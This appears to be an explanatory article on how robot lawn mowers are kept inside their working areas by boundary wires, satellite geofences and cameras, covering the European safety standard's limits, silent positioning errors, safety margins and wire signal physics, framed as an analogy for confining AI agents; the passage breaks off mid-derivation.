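# Boundary wires and software geofences: how reliably a robot mower stays inside its permitted area, and what that says about confining AI agents

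## Robot mowers and the three ways to mark their limits

A robot lawn mower is a battery-powered machine that cuts a lawn on a schedule without anyone steering it. It leaves its charging station, cuts for an hour or two, and drives back to recharge. The ground where its owner allows it to operate is called its working area. For most of the machine's history, a wire around the lawn marked the edge of this area, but most new models use software instead. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision. Their developers also use software to limit which systems and data an agent may use and which actions it may take. The mower is a simple physical case for studying how well such limits hold.

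Robot mowers are light, and most move at about the pace of a slow walk. Virant's *Best robot lawn mowers 2026*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, lists models that weigh between 6.1 and 18.7 kilograms, most of which cut a strip 16 to 22 centimetres wide. The blades pivot on a spinning disc and give way when they hit something hard, which makes them less likely to jam than fixed blades.

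Robot mower blades are small but can still injure people. *How do Automower® Robotic Lawn Mowers work?*, from the Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna, describes the company's blades as razor-sharp. In 2018 the German consumer association Stiftung Warentest tested eight mowers with mock feet and fingers. All eight detected a simulated standing child, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling one (The Star, 2018). Many mowers have gained cameras since then. Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* gives top marks for safety to every model it recommends, but the American organisation still advises owners to keep children off the lawn while the mower is running. In Britain, robot mowers have to meet European safety standards, and Which? also tests them with a probe fitted with a training shoe.

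A robot mower works without an operator, and for most of its working day nobody watches it. It cuts such a narrow strip that a lawn a person can mow in an hour takes it far longer, and Consumer Reports warns buyers to expect it to move about the garden for hours, pausing to recharge. Some owners let it run at night. One tester, Duncton (2026), in *The best robot lawn mowers for 2026, as tested by our experts*, judged a model quiet enough to run at any hour without waking the neighbours. Virant advises against mowing in the evening or at night because hedgehogs are active then, and a mower may not distinguish them from other obstacles.

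The owner can prepare the working area by picking up toys, calling the children in and shutting the dog in the house, but nobody has prepared the ground beyond it. There may be a road, a pond, a swimming pool, or a neighbour's garden with a child on the grass who doesn't know the mower exists. The harm an error does depends on what lies there. A mower that goes twenty centimetres too far may cut down some tulips in a flower bed, but at the edge of a pool it may fall in and be ruined. A bumper that reacts to a garden chair does not detect open water or the drop from a kerb, so the boundary may be the only safeguard at those edges.

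### Wire, geofence and learned boundary

The oldest of the three is the boundary wire, a loop of cable that the owner pegs down or buries just below the surface, around the lawn and around any pond or flower bed within it. Consumer NZ's *Robot lawn mower buying guide* explains that the base station sends a low-voltage current through the loop, creating an electromagnetic field that sensors on the mower detect, which stops the machine from leaving. The mower doesn't need a map or an estimate of its own position to turn back at the wire, so the basic wired models can move at random until the whole lawn is short.

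A geofence exists only as a line of coordinates in the mower's memory. The software keeps comparing that line with its estimate of where the mower is. The owner sets the line by steering the mower around with a phone or by editing a map in an app. The position usually comes from satellites. Ordinary satellite navigation can be metres out, which is too inaccurate beside a flower bed, so these mowers use real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), in which a reference station at a fixed point supplies corrections that reduce the error to a few centimetres in good conditions. Duncton had to put a pole in the ground to hold the station for one such model.

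With a learned boundary, a trained model infers the limit from sensor data, for example by separating grass from paving in a camera image, and the owner may never enter a limit. The LawnMaster OcuMow 16, a £299.99 mower of this general type, navigates by camera and ultrasonic sensors and has no wire, map or app. It drives in a straight line until a sensor or the bumper detects an edge or an obstacle, then turns and heads another way. Duncton liked it, but pointed out that the owner can't tell it where the boundaries are, so it works only on lawns with clear borders such as a fence, a wall or a path. The next model up comes with five metres of magnetic strip, which serves as a physical boundary in front of ponds and flower beds, where a mistaken edge would be expensive.

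Many of the more expensive machines combine these methods. The Worx Landroid Vision Cloud finds the edges of the lawn with its camera on a first drive and stores them as a map, which its software then enforces as a geofence. It locates itself by RTK in the open and by camera where trees weaken the satellite signal. Duncton also tested the Segway Navimow i208, which carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It took 200,000 measurements a second and mapped a lawn of 100 square metres almost at once. A mower like this can find its place on a stored map without waiting for a satellite signal, so "wire-free" covers machines that stay on the lawn in different ways.

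### From wire to wire-free

The trade-show article *The robot lawnmower* begins the history in 1969 with the American MowBot, a battery-powered machine that weighed 57 kilograms and could mow up to 280 square metres. Husqvarna believes its 1995 Solar Mower was the first commercial robot mower, which is hard to reconcile with the MowBot unless the claim depends on the company's other phrase, "fully automated". The Solar Mower had a boundary wire as an accessory. According to a Man of Many article first published as sponsored content, the mower and its wire both caused plenty of trouble, but customers grew fond of the machine anyway.

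A version with a rechargeable battery, for lawns of up to 500 square metres, followed in 1998. In 2012 Bosch's Indego mapped the lawn so that it could cut in parallel strips. Husqvarna added satellite positioning to two models in 2015, to assist navigation and to trace stolen machines. In 2019 a smaller company, founded in Italy, introduced commercial camera guidance for mowing without a wire or an external antenna. Husqvarna introduced the CEORA, a satellite-guided mower that needs no wire, in 2022 for commercial turf of up to 75,000 square metres. It followed with wire-free models for home gardens in 2023.

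After that, the market shifted quickly to wire-free mowers. In April 2024 a Which? page for householders still described robot mowers as machines that move around an area marked by border wire. In 2025, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), manufacturers shipped 1.32 million wire-free mowers, 182.4% more than the year before, while shipments of wired models fell by 10.1%. Wire-free models made up 66.2% of the total. IDC's growth rates imply that their share was about 38% in 2024, so wired models went from a majority of shipments to a minority in one year.

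By the summer of 2026, a shopper who wanted a wired mower had to look for one. None of the nine mowers that Consumer Reports tested needed a perimeter wire, and six of Duncton's seven top picks were wire-free. The seventh, the wired Stihl iMOW 5, was the most expensive at £1,729, although Virant found that wire-free mowers usually cost more than wired ones. Husqvarna, which had built its business on wired mowers, brought out 13 new wire-free models, which Rural Lifestyle Dealer reported was the company's largest launch. Husqvarna Group followed for 2026 with seven mowers that use cameras and image recognition.

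Wire-free mowers will take over more slowly in gardens than in shops. Husqvarna (2026) reports that over four million of its robot mowers are installed worldwide. Its wire-free models for home gardens date only from 2023, so a large share of the mowers now in use probably still rely on a boundary wire. American supply is also uncertain. Consumer Reports notes that a federal ban of July 2026, imposed on national security grounds, keeps new foreign-made robot mowers off the American market, though shops may still sell models that the Federal Communications Commission had already approved. IDC reports that the six largest wire-free brands are all Chinese.

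### Why owners gave up the wire, and who should keep it

Laying a boundary wire takes an owner working alone two to five hours, depending on the size of the property, according to Husqvarna, which recommends paying an expert. For the lidar-equipped Navimow, most of the setup consisted of Duncton charging it, connecting it to Wi-Fi, letting it update its software and agreeing to automatic mapping. A wire also needs upkeep. Consumer NZ notes that damage to it disrupts mowing, and an owner who digs a new flower bed has to move the cable to match. With a stored boundary, the same change takes a few strokes on a phone, and a family that moves house can take the mower along and leave nothing in the ground. IDC adds manufacturers' reasons for moving away from wires, chiefly that the navigation technology had matured and Chinese supply chains had made it cheaper.

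All of these reasons concern convenience and cost, not whether a wire-free mower stays inside its boundary more reliably. Consumer NZ comes closest to claiming that when it says virtual boundaries, unlike wires, can't be damaged. But a virtual boundary works only while the mower's estimate of its own position is right. Consumer NZ warns in the same guide that tall trees, buildings or a valley can interfere with the satellite signal and throw off that estimate so badly that the mower could run into a pool.

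Consumer NZ therefore still recommends a wired model for properties with poor satellite reception. It also considers wire a good fit for smaller properties and for gardens where the mowing area and no-mow zones stay fixed. Which? gardening editor Ceri Thomas, who is thinking of the owner's effort, instead suggests a model without a perimeter wire as the simplest option. For matching a mower to a site, Consumer NZ's advice seems the safer starting point, but it concerns satellite reception, and a lidar mower may manage well under trees where a satellite model would fail. Virant expects lidar to work beneath heavy tree cover, though dense weeds can still register as permanent obstacles. Cameras need well-defined lawn edges, and Consumer Reports cautions that some perform worse at night.

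A buyer can't tell from the test scores which boundary holds best. Which? and Consumer Reports both describe their tests in some detail, covering the cut, the handling of obstacles, ease of use and the danger to feet, but neither lists how often each mower crossed its boundary.

### How a boundary can fail

Localisation means estimating where the machine is. A mower that relies on a geofence to avoid a pond has to do this continuously, because it can stop two metres short of the water only if it can estimate how far away the water is. A mower with a boundary wire around the same pond does not need that estimate, because it can turn back when it reaches the wire.

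When nothing outside the machine corrects that estimate, errors accumulate, which engineers call drift. Suppose a mower passes under a large tree, loses its satellite signal and falls back on counting the turns of its wheels. If the wheels slip on wet grass by 2%, then after 20 metres the calculated position is 40 centimetres from the true one. The gap grows until the mower reaches open sky or a landmark its sensors can match to the map.

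A fail-safe design puts the machine into a safe state when something goes wrong. For a mower, that usually means standing still with the blades stopped. Husqvarna says, for example, that an Automower's lift sensor shuts off the blades automatically when a child picks up the running mower. The same principle can apply at the boundary, but only if the machine can detect that something has gone wrong.

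A mower can sometimes detect that its boundary information has failed. When it loses its signal, that information is missing, and the mower can register the loss. Virant describes a satellite-guided mower that drives under a heavy canopy or close to a tall building, loses its signal and stops. The owner comes home to a half-mown lawn, which is annoying but harmless.

In a silent error, the mower has boundary information, but the information is wrong and no alarm goes off. Suppose satellite signals bounce off the wall of the house and shift the mower's calculated position by half a metre. The calculated position is still inside the geofence, so the mower keeps cutting and goes over the edge of the pool that Consumer NZ warns about. A camera mower can also leave its permitted area without an alarm where the lawn runs into rough meadow and the image shows no clear edge.

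The same obstruction can leave a mower stopped on the grass or send it into the water, depending on whether the mower loses its position or gets a wrong one. Wired mowers can also go wrong without warning, since an owner can peg the cable on the wrong side of a flower bed and the mower will follow it. But that mistake stays in one place, so the owner can find and fix it, while an error in an estimated position can come and go as the satellites move. Does replacing the wire with software make it less certain that a mower will stay inside its area, and if so, in what way?

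## What a guarantee of containment promises

A containment guarantee specifies how far and how often a machine may leave its permitted area, and the assumptions under which those limits hold. People use the word "guarantee" for three different things, and a mower can have one without the others.

A requirement in a safety standard sets a limit that manufacturers must meet, and someone checks the design against it before the model goes on sale. A mathematical proof shows that a machine of a given design never crosses the line if the sensors, the brakes and the ground behave as the designer assumed. An observed frequency is the number of times a group of mowers crossed their boundaries in a given number of hours.

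Counting boundary crossings needs the fewest assumptions, but it takes a great deal of mowing. If a group of mowers runs for a total of n hours without crossing, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. Suppose a mower works 600 hours in a season. If three mowers finish a season without crossing, the tester can conclude at that confidence level that a mower crosses less than once a season on average, which is not very reassuring for a lawn beside a pond. To show that it crosses less than once in a hundred seasons, the tester would need 300 mowers to finish a season without crossing. The result would also apply only to gardens like those in the trial, so a tester who used open lawns would learn little about mowers on a lawn beside a tall house. Buyers have no such counts, so they rely mainly on the safety standard.

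### The rule for the working area

Europe's safety standard for robot mowers, EN 50636-2-107, covers machines with batteries of up to 75 volts. It follows the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60335-2-107. Clause 22.104 sets the rules for the working area. Its present wording comes from *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), an amendment by the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) that brought the European text into line with the main international changes up to 2020. When the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the EU legal requirements the standard covers.

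Under the clause, a mower in automatic mode "shall not be able to leave the working area". The next sentence limits how far it may cross the boundary to one full length of the machine. The two sentences are consistent if "leave" means getting the whole body across, since a 60-centimetre mower whose front is 60 centimetres past the line still has its back end on it. The allowance is larger for longer mowers and doesn't depend on what lies beyond the boundary. If there is a pool half a metre past the line, the 60-centimetre mower can reach the water without breaking the rule.

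If someone puts a mower down outside its working area, such as in a neighbour's garden, it must not operate more than 1 metre from the boundary unless a person is controlling it by hand.

When a mower loses any signal it needs to recognise the working area, it must stop its blades within 5 seconds. It may travel no more than 1 metre, or keep moving as long as it stays within 1 metre of where it lost the signal. The second option lets it turn on the spot or drive in a tight circle while it tries to pick up the signal again. At 0.4 metres per second, a mower that drove straight on would travel the full metre in 2.5 seconds, and its blades could legally turn for another 2.5. The 5 seconds start when the signal disappears, so a program that waits 3 seconds to confirm the loss has only 2 left to stop the blades. If the signal comes back, the mower may resume by itself after the usual start-up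 warning.

CENELEC has testers check all this by inspection, measurement and practical test. If a mower relies on an electronic circuit to comply, they also introduce faults into the circuit, one at a time. With a fault present, the limits on travelling distance and stopping time double to 2 metres and 10 seconds, and a person must then restart the blades by hand. The wording doesn't make clear whether the allowance of one machine length also doubles. If the circuit runs a program, the software must also contain measures against a listed set of errors, and an annex explains how to evaluate the software.

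The boundary may come from a "perimeter delimiter", of which a boundary wire is the standard example, or from a "pre-programmed area", which describes a geofence. The same distances and times apply to both, so a manufacturer that drops the wire must still meet them. The other differences in the clause are small. A boundary wire has to stay within a low voltage limit. The mower must go through a restart procedure before it works by itself again if somebody changes a stored area, but not if an owner moves a wire. A camera mower with no map is harder to fit into either category, because nobody has programmed an area and there may be no device around the lawn.

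All of these limits are measured from the boundary that someone has defined. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017) describes the working area as "any defined area in which the machine can function automatically". If the owner steers the mower along the wrong side of a flower bed during set-up, the bed falls inside the working area, and a mower that later cuts down the flowers is still within these limits.

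Set-up is also partly exempt. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021) does not count a mower as being in automatic mode while it drives around by itself to establish its working area with its blades stopped, so the limits for that mode do not apply. The European definition of 2021 has no such exemption, although a mower on its first drive has no boundary to stay inside yet.

The 2021 limits still appear to be current. A fourth European amendment, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), had reached the final-vote stage by January 2026, but the stated purpose of its 2023 draft was to change the rule on obstruction sensors. Work on a full second edition began in 2024. According to *EN 50636-2-107 Edition 2* (2024), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), the new edition will align the standard with the EU Machinery Regulation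 of 2023, which also has rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning.

The international standard is still in its second edition, from 2017, with amendments from 2020 and 2021. CSA Group (2022) and an American industry body adopted that version for North America. IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) is a draft of a possible successor that would cover robot mowers with batteries of up to 250 volts.

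### Missing signals and wrong ones

The rule on lost signals needs a starting point, the instant at which a signal fails to arrive. A silent error has no such instant. With a reflected satellite signal, the receiver is still receiving and the mower still gets a fresh position every moment. The 1-metre and 5-second limits never come into play. (It is also debatable whether a satellite signal counts as "required" in a mower that can fall back on other sensors.)

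The limit of one machine length does apply to silent errors. It makes no exception for the cause, so it covers a mower whose position is wrong as well as one that has lost its position altogether. This makes it the strongest requirement in the clause, but also the hardest to check. The clause does not specify how long the practical test should last or whether the lawn should be beside a building or a row of trees, so a mower could pass in an open field and fail in a courtyard.

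The committee was much more specific about collisions. The Slovenian edition of the same amendment, SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), limits the energy of an impact to 5 joules, and the force to 260 newtons for the first half second and 130 newtons after that. If a mower relies on a non-contact sensor to slow down before it hits something, the sensor must respond to a cylinder 70 millimetres wide and 400 millimetres high. The cylinder matches the colour of the background and the temperature of the surroundings, to make it hard for a camera or a heat sensor to detect.

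IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) requires testers to put a model of a kneeling child's foot in front of a running mower, in up to ten positions, and the moving blades must not touch it. Clause 22.104 has no comparable test for the boundary, such as one with a reflecting wall, a simulated satellite signal that is half a metre off, or a lawn that fades into meadow. Such a test would be the most useful addition to the next edition.

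The fault tests catch some wrong signals. Their list of faults, taken from the general part of the appliance standard, covers broken connections, short circuits and failed chips. An internal failure that makes a positioning chip report the wrong position should count as a fault, and the mower would have to stop within the doubled limits. But when the position is wrong because the signal reflected off a wall, there is no fault, since the chip and every other part of the mower are working as designed.

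Interference could also distort a boundary signal. For the stop button's circuit, CENELEC requires two electromagnetic tests as well as the fault tests, but clause 22.104 lists only the fault tests. The general part of the standard may still require electromagnetic tests. Even then, they would show only whether interference disrupts the electronics, and a mower whose electronics work properly can still drive into a pond.

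The software evaluation covers errors inside the computer, such as a stuck memory bit or a processor clock that runs at the wrong speed. Engineers expect roughly this level of protection from "class B" software. *Software Classes*, a guide from the American chipmaker Microchip, defines class B as software that includes code to prevent hazards when something other than the software fails. Class C is stricter. An older edition of IEC's general part required it wherever a software failure alone would cause a hazard.

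By that older test, a geofence arguably belongs in class C, because a programming mistake in the position estimate could by itself send the mower into the road. A wired mower also uses software to read the sensors and order the turn, but it has much less code that could be wrong. Clause 22.104 nevertheless refers to the same table of errors for both. Even class C would not help with reflected signals, because it protects against errors in the calculation, not in the measurements it uses.

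### A proof and the error it assumes

A designer can promise more than a test can show, as long as the assumptions hold. Let x be the mower's position, and let h(x) be a number that is zero or more inside the working area and negative outside it, such as the distance to the nearest edge with a minus sign when the mower is outside. The designer wants to show that if h(x) is at least 0 when the mower starts, the controller will keep it at least 0. Mathematicians call an area invariant if whatever starts inside it stays inside it.

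With the exact position, the controller would only have to brake early enough. In practice it has an estimate, x̂, so the proof needs two assumptions. One is that the estimate is never wrong by more than a distance e. The other is that h changes by at most L for every metre of movement. Together they give:

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L × e

If the controller keeps h(x̂) at L × e or more, h(x) cannot be negative and the mower must be inside. This confines the mower to a slightly smaller lawn, set back from the real edge. When h is the distance to the edge, L is 1, because driving one metre changes that distance by at most one metre. The mower must then keep its estimated position at least e from the edge, plus whatever distance it needs for stopping. Engineers call this total the margin.

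Imagine a mower approaching a straight boundary with a pool behind it. If its position error never exceeds 5 centimetres and it needs 15 centimetres to stop, the controller must trigger the stop when the estimated distance from the front of the mower to the boundary falls to 20 centimetres. In the worst case, the true distance at that moment is 15 centimetres, and the mower stops with its front exactly on the boundary.

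Now suppose that a nearby wall shifts the estimate by 50 centimetres, so that the mower seems further from the pool than it is. The controller again orders the stop at an estimated 20 centimetres from the edge, but the front of the mower is already 30 centimetres past it. The mower would stop 45 centimetres past the edge, but it would probably fall into the water first.

The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the error was false. If the mower is 60 centimetres long, it did not exceed the limit of one machine length in the accident. A tester counting crossings would record one.

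If the designer assumed an error of 50 centimetres from the start, the margin would be 65 centimetres, and the mower would miss about 24% of a square lawn of 100 square metres. With the margin of 20 centimetres, it misses about 8%. Few people would buy a robot mower that left them a quarter of the lawn to cut, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to assume a small error.

Published accuracy figures are a weak basis for that assumption, because they usually describe typical performance and not the worst case. Suppose a receiver is accurate to within 5 centimetres 95% of the time and gives a new position every second. In a two-hour session, about 360 positions will be off by more than that. Most of these errors do no harm, because the mower is in the middle of the lawn. But the errors caused by a wall occur several in a row and close to the wall, which is often where the lawn ends.

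Drift is easier to allow for, because it grows with the distance driven. If a mower's last satellite position was accurate to 5 centimetres and its wheels never slip by more than 2% of the distance, the error after d metres is at most 0.05 + 0.02 × d metres, ignoring errors of direction. A mower whose margin allows for 25 centimetres of error can then drive 10 metres before it has to stop. It cannot measure its error, but it can measure the distance driven since its last good position and stop in time. The method fails if the wheels slip by more than 2%, which is quite possible on a muddy slope.

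### How a mower gets out

An escape can begin with an undetected boundary error, which is a silent error that takes the mower over the edge.

In other cases the mower detects the problem but stops too late. It may have lost its signal close to the edge, or the software may have waited too long to stop it.

Brakes and wheels can also fail. Even if the command to stop comes in time, a motor may not respond, or the mower may slide down a wet bank with its wheels locked.

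For one mower over one season, the expected number of escapes is roughly:

escapes = U + D × p + M

U is the number of escapes caused by undetected boundary errors. D is the number of times the mower detects a boundary problem near the edge, and p is the share of those times when it stops too late. M is the number of escapes caused by failed brakes or wheels.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the mower detects a lost signal near the edge 50 times a season and stops too late once in 10,000 times. That gives 0.005 escapes a season. Failed brakes and wheels add 0.001. If an undetected error takes the mower over the edge once in ten seasons, U is 0.1 and the total is 0.106. Eliminating late stops and brake and wheel failures would then prevent only about 6% of escapes.

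The parts are not fully independent. On wet grass, the wheels slip, which makes the position estimate less accurate, and the mower takes longer to stop. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or causes errors in several safeguards at once. A designer who measures position error and stopping distance separately on a dry day will underestimate both for wet grass.

The safety standard is most detailed about problems the mower can detect. Its limits of 1 metre and 5 seconds reduce p, as does the requirement that these limits no more than double when a circuit fails. For U, the standard sets only a limit of one machine length and prescribes no test for a wrong position.

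Replacing the wire with software should barely change M, since a wet bank is equally slippery for both kinds of mower. It may well raise D, because satellite signals drop out under trees, but in most of those cases the mower just stops on the grass. U is more uncertain, because it depends on how each kind of boundary can be wrong without the mower detecting it.

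## The boundary wire

A boundary wire can give a mower wrong information without triggering an alarm, but only in a few ways, because the mower senses the wire directly.

### A field with two directions

The wire begins and ends at the charging station, where a generator drives an alternating current around the loop. The current creates a magnetic field whose lines circle the wire, so near the ground the field points up on one side and down on the other. Both directions swap when the current reverses, so the field just inside the loop is always opposite to the field just outside it.

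The mower carries small coils, and the wire's changing magnetic field induces a voltage in each one. The field points in opposite directions on the two sides of the wire, and reversing the field reverses the voltage, so the software can use the voltage to determine which side each coil is on.

The field is very weak. For a long straight wire, its strength is

B = 0.2 × I / r

where B is in microtesla, the current I is in amperes and the distance r is in metres. In *Radio/magnetic field*, a thread on the website Physics Forums, the owner of a Bosch mower put the current in its loop at about 150 milliamperes. That gives 0.03 microtesla at 1 metre and 0.003 microtesla at 10 metres. The formula agrees with ETSI's *EN 303 447 V1.3.1* (2022), a radio standard for wired mowers from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which puts the field of a 500-milliampere loop at 0.1 microtesla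 at a distance of 1 metre.

A real boundary wire forms a closed loop. The fields from its sides point the same way inside the loop and add up, while outside it the fields from the near and far sides partly cancel, so the signal fades faster. ETSI bases its tests on a garden of 10 by 20 metres, its figure for the European average. At the centre of a garden that size, a current of 150 milliamperes in the wire produces a field of about 0.013 microtesla.

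The Earth's magnetic field is about 50 microtesla in northern Europe, more than 1,500 times as strong as the wire's at 1 metre. If the current were steady, the mower would have to detect the wire's 0.03 microtesla in a reading that changes by about that much when the machine tilts by a tenth of a degree. An alternating current avoids this problem because a coil responds only to changes in the field, and the Earth's field is practically constant. A higher frequency also induces a higher voltage. At 10 kilohertz, which ETSI treats as typical, a coil with 500 turns of one square centimetre each would deliver about 0.1 millivolt at 1 metre from the wire, which an amplifier can boost to a usable level.

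The signal needs a shape that looks different upside down, because its highs and lows swap when the mower crosses the wire. A plain sine wave turned upside down looks exactly like the same wave half a cycle later, so a mower without a synchronised clock could not use it to tell inside from outside. The Bosch owner describes a repeating pattern of high, low, high, low, high, high, low, low. On one side of the wire, the double high comes immediately before the double low, and on the other side the order is reversed. An early Swedish design gets the same result by adding a 16 kilohertz wave to an 8 kilohertz wave, which gives the combined wave peaks and troughs of different shapes.

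Husqvarna's first Solar Mower measured only the strength of the field, and turned back when the field became strong enough. But the field is strong on both sides of the wire. If the mower slid across, or somebody pushed it across, it turned away from the wire and drove farther outside the permitted area, stopping only after about 4 metres, when the field had become too weak.

### When the mower turns and when it stops

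Later mowers use the direction of the field as well as its strength. One model has three sensors. If one front sensor goes past the wire by a set distance, which can be 20 to 45 centimetres, the mower stops, backs up and rotates until all three sensors are inside again. If all three are outside, it stops its blades and wheels and displays a message. It does the same if it receives no signal, and the message stays until the signal returns.

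The last rule applies everywhere on the lawn, even 10 metres from the nearest edge. Holgersson (2020), in *A Robotic Working Tool and Work Area Boundary Sensing Method*, a Husqvarna patent application, explains that constant reception lets the mower detect a dead wire before reaching it. A mower that used the signal only as a cue to turn round would drive over a dead wire, because it would never get the cue. Requiring a constant signal makes the wire fail-safe against a power cut, a broken cable and a failed generator.

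Wired mowers differ in what they do when the signal comes back. The radio standard, whose full title begins *Short Range Devices (SRD)*, divides them into two classes. An RMI1 mower stays where it is until someone restarts it. An RMI2 mower keeps its receiver on while it waits and can restart by itself. Both must first enter a safe mode, which has the same limits of 1 metre and 5 seconds as the safety standard.

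ETSI introduced the two classes because a waiting RMI2 mower is a receiver working without its transmitter, which lets testers measure the stray radio emissions of the receiver alone. ETSI calls the waiting mode a "comfort function". The difference hardly matters for containment, since a mower that restarts has its boundary back. It may matter more to an owner repairing the wire beside an RMI2 mower, because a successful repair could start the machine, though only after its warning. The mower brand Robomow advises owners to disconnect the charging station from the power supply before they work on the wire.

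### Cut wires and bad repairs

The mower detects a cut wire very reliably. The loop is a single circuit, so a cut at any point stops the current, and the field disappears from the whole lawn. Robomow attributes breaks to spades, scarifiers, feet that catch on the cable, and mowers that cut through a cable on the surface. Voles and corrosion also break the wire, but more slowly. A light on the charging station usually flashes to show that the circuit is broken.

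When a wire is only partly broken, the mower may run normally or stop for no apparent reason, depending on the weather. Robomow warns that this fault is much harder to find than a complete break because some current still flows. It could be harder still to find with an RMI2 mower, which may stop and restart several times without the owner finding out. The mower still stays inside the wire because it stops whenever the signal fails.

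A bad repair could be more dangerous than the cut. To keep a mower out of a pond in the middle of a lawn, the owner runs the wire from the lawn's edge to the pond, around it, and back alongside itself. The currents in the two parallel stretches flow in opposite directions, so their fields cancel and the mower drives across them. If a spade cuts both stretches, the owner has four ends to join and can join them wrongly in two ways.

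Laying the wire the wrong way round an island, such as the pond, reverses the current there, so the mower reads "outside" on the grass next to it. The mower detects this mistake, as well as a wire connected to the wrong terminal of the charging station, and Husqvarna's support page *Outside work area* lists both among the causes of that error message.

The other mistake is to join the two ends that lead back to the edge of the lawn. The outer loop is then complete, so the light on the station shows no fault and the mower receives a good signal all over the lawn. But no current flows around the pond, so there is no boundary there. The owner may discover the mistake only when the mower is in the water. An owner can guard against this by watching the mower approach every pond and flower bed after a repair.

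### Weak signals and the neighbour's loop

The signal in the middle of a large lawn can be too weak for the mower to detect reliably. Doubling the length and width of a loop halves the field at its centre, even if the station keeps the current the same. Iron fences, steel girders and reinforced concrete can weaken the signal further, so a lawn on a concrete roof is a difficult site.

The mower compensates by amplifying the signal more, but this also amplifies interference from its own motors and electronics. According to Holgersson, a working wire can then seem dead, or the field can seem to change direction, as if the mower had crossed the wire. A mobile phone receiving a call nearby could be enough to make the mower stop and turn repeatedly in the middle of the lawn. These false alarms are annoying and leave the grass uncut, but the mower is still inside the boundary.

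Holgersson deals with weak signals by using fewer sensors. If the control board is at the front, the front sensor picks up more interference than the rear one, so in the middle of the lawn the mower relies on the rear sensor alone. Near the wire, where the signal is strong and the mower must detect exactly which part of its body has crossed, it uses both. This seems sensible, because an accurate front sensor is of little use 10 metres from the boundary.

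Interference would cause a more serious error if it made a dead wire seem live or hid a crossing, and ETSI requires a test for each. In the first, testers hold the mower in the middle of a loop, switch on an interfering field and then switch off the boundary signal. The mower must detect the loss and go into safe mode. In the second, they leave the boundary signal on and move the wire past the mower, no faster than the mower would drive, until the mower is outside the loop. The mower must respond as its manual describes. Testers repeat both tests with interference at other frequencies.

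The test is hard. At 10 kilohertz, the interfering field is 0.1 microtesla, about seven times the field that a 150-milliampere loop produces in the middle of ETSI's standard garden. It represents a neighbour's loop 1 metre away carrying 500 milliamperes, the closest spacing and highest current that the industry's guidance allows. The test is also closer to a test with a wrong signal than anything in the safety standard's rules for the working area.

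But the testers use a plain, continuous wave instead of another mower's coded signal. ETSI chose this because manufacturers use too many different signals for any one to be representative, and it considers a plain wave of the same energy sufficient. The test shows whether a strong field overwhelms the real signal, but not whether the mower would accept a neighbour's signal as its own.

To prevent that, manufacturers give loops different codes or different intervals between repetitions. If two neighbours owned the same model and used the same code, the strip between their loops would still read as "outside". But a mower that slid all the way across the strip would receive a valid "inside" signal next door and could go on mowing there without an alarm. This needs two failures at once and is probably rare. The same would happen if someone deliberately laid a loop with the same code.

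A mower cannot detect that its wire is in the wrong place. An owner can peg the wire on the wrong side of a flower bed, or lay it in roughly the right place but too close to a hazard. Husqvarna recommends leaving at least 35 centimetres between the wire and a slope or other obstacle. The company also lists a boundary too close to a slope as a cause of problems with its satellite-guided models, whose owners set a virtual boundary instead of laying a wire.

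### Overshoot

Even with a perfect signal, a mower travels some distance after its sensor crosses the line. If it moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a, that distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Take a mower that drives at 0.4 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds to process the signal and start braking. It covers 8 centimetres before the brakes act. The rest depends on the ground. On a bank that slopes down towards the boundary at an angle θ, the greatest possible deceleration is

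a = g × (μ × cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the grass. The formula assumes that the mower's whole weight rests on braked wheels, which flatters most mowers.

On a slope of 11 degrees with good grip (μ = 0.5), braking takes another 3 centimetres, for a total of 11. If the grass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, braking takes 15 centimetres and the total is 23. At 0.20, the braking distance is about 1.5 metres. Below 0.194, gravity is stronger than friction and the mower slides until the ground levels out or something stops it. These friction values are only illustrative, but the risk rises suddenly as grip falls. Going from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 12 centimetres, while going from 0.25 to 0.20 adds well over a metre and takes the mower past the limit of one machine length.

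This distance is added to any overlap distance the mower has. A mower that reacts only when its front sensor is 20 centimetres past the wire would stop 31 centimetres past it in good conditions and 43 centimetres past it on wet grass.

Robomow's advice to owners fits this calculation. When a mower stands outside its wire and the app displays "Crossed outside", the company says the cause is typically a mistake in the installation and only rarely a fault in the mower. It lists wires too close to the edge, slopes steeper than the permitted 11 degrees, and slopes within that limit when the grass is wet. The company has an interest in blaming the installation, but the physics supports its explanation for wet slopes.

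The mower itself can make the ground slippery. In *Radio/magnetic field*, the Bosch owner complains that the machine followed the wire so often that it wore away the grass and left muddy tracks. The wheels then lost their grip at the boundary, where the mower needed it most.

A mower that slides over the wire usually detects this because its sensors read "outside" one after another. It can stop its blades to protect anyone standing there, but stopping the wheels does not help if they are already locked and sliding. The owner of a steep lawn can prevent such escapes by laying the wire further from the edge or keeping the mower in the charging station when it rains.

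### A signal, not a barrier

A boundary wire keeps a mower in only if the mower's sensors and software respond to it. If they fail in a way the mower's own checks miss, the mower can drive over the wire without slowing down, whereas a garden wall would stop it even if its software had crashed. The patent text *Robotic Work Tool, System, and Method for Operation Thereof* accurately describes a machine that is "programmed to remain in the work area".

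A wired mower also depends on software, so it is misleading to treat the choice between a wire and a geofence as hardware against software. In the mower Holgersson describes, a processor reads the sensors, carries out instructions from its memory and controls the motors. He notes that some existing mowers could adopt his method with little more than a software upgrade. An update could therefore change how a mower responds to its boundary even if the wire stays in place, and a faulty update could make the response worse.

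What distinguishes the wire is that it lies in the ground at the limit itself. A short calculation shows how much this helps. If a coil passes at height h above the wire, and x is its horizontal distance from the wire, the vertical part of the field is

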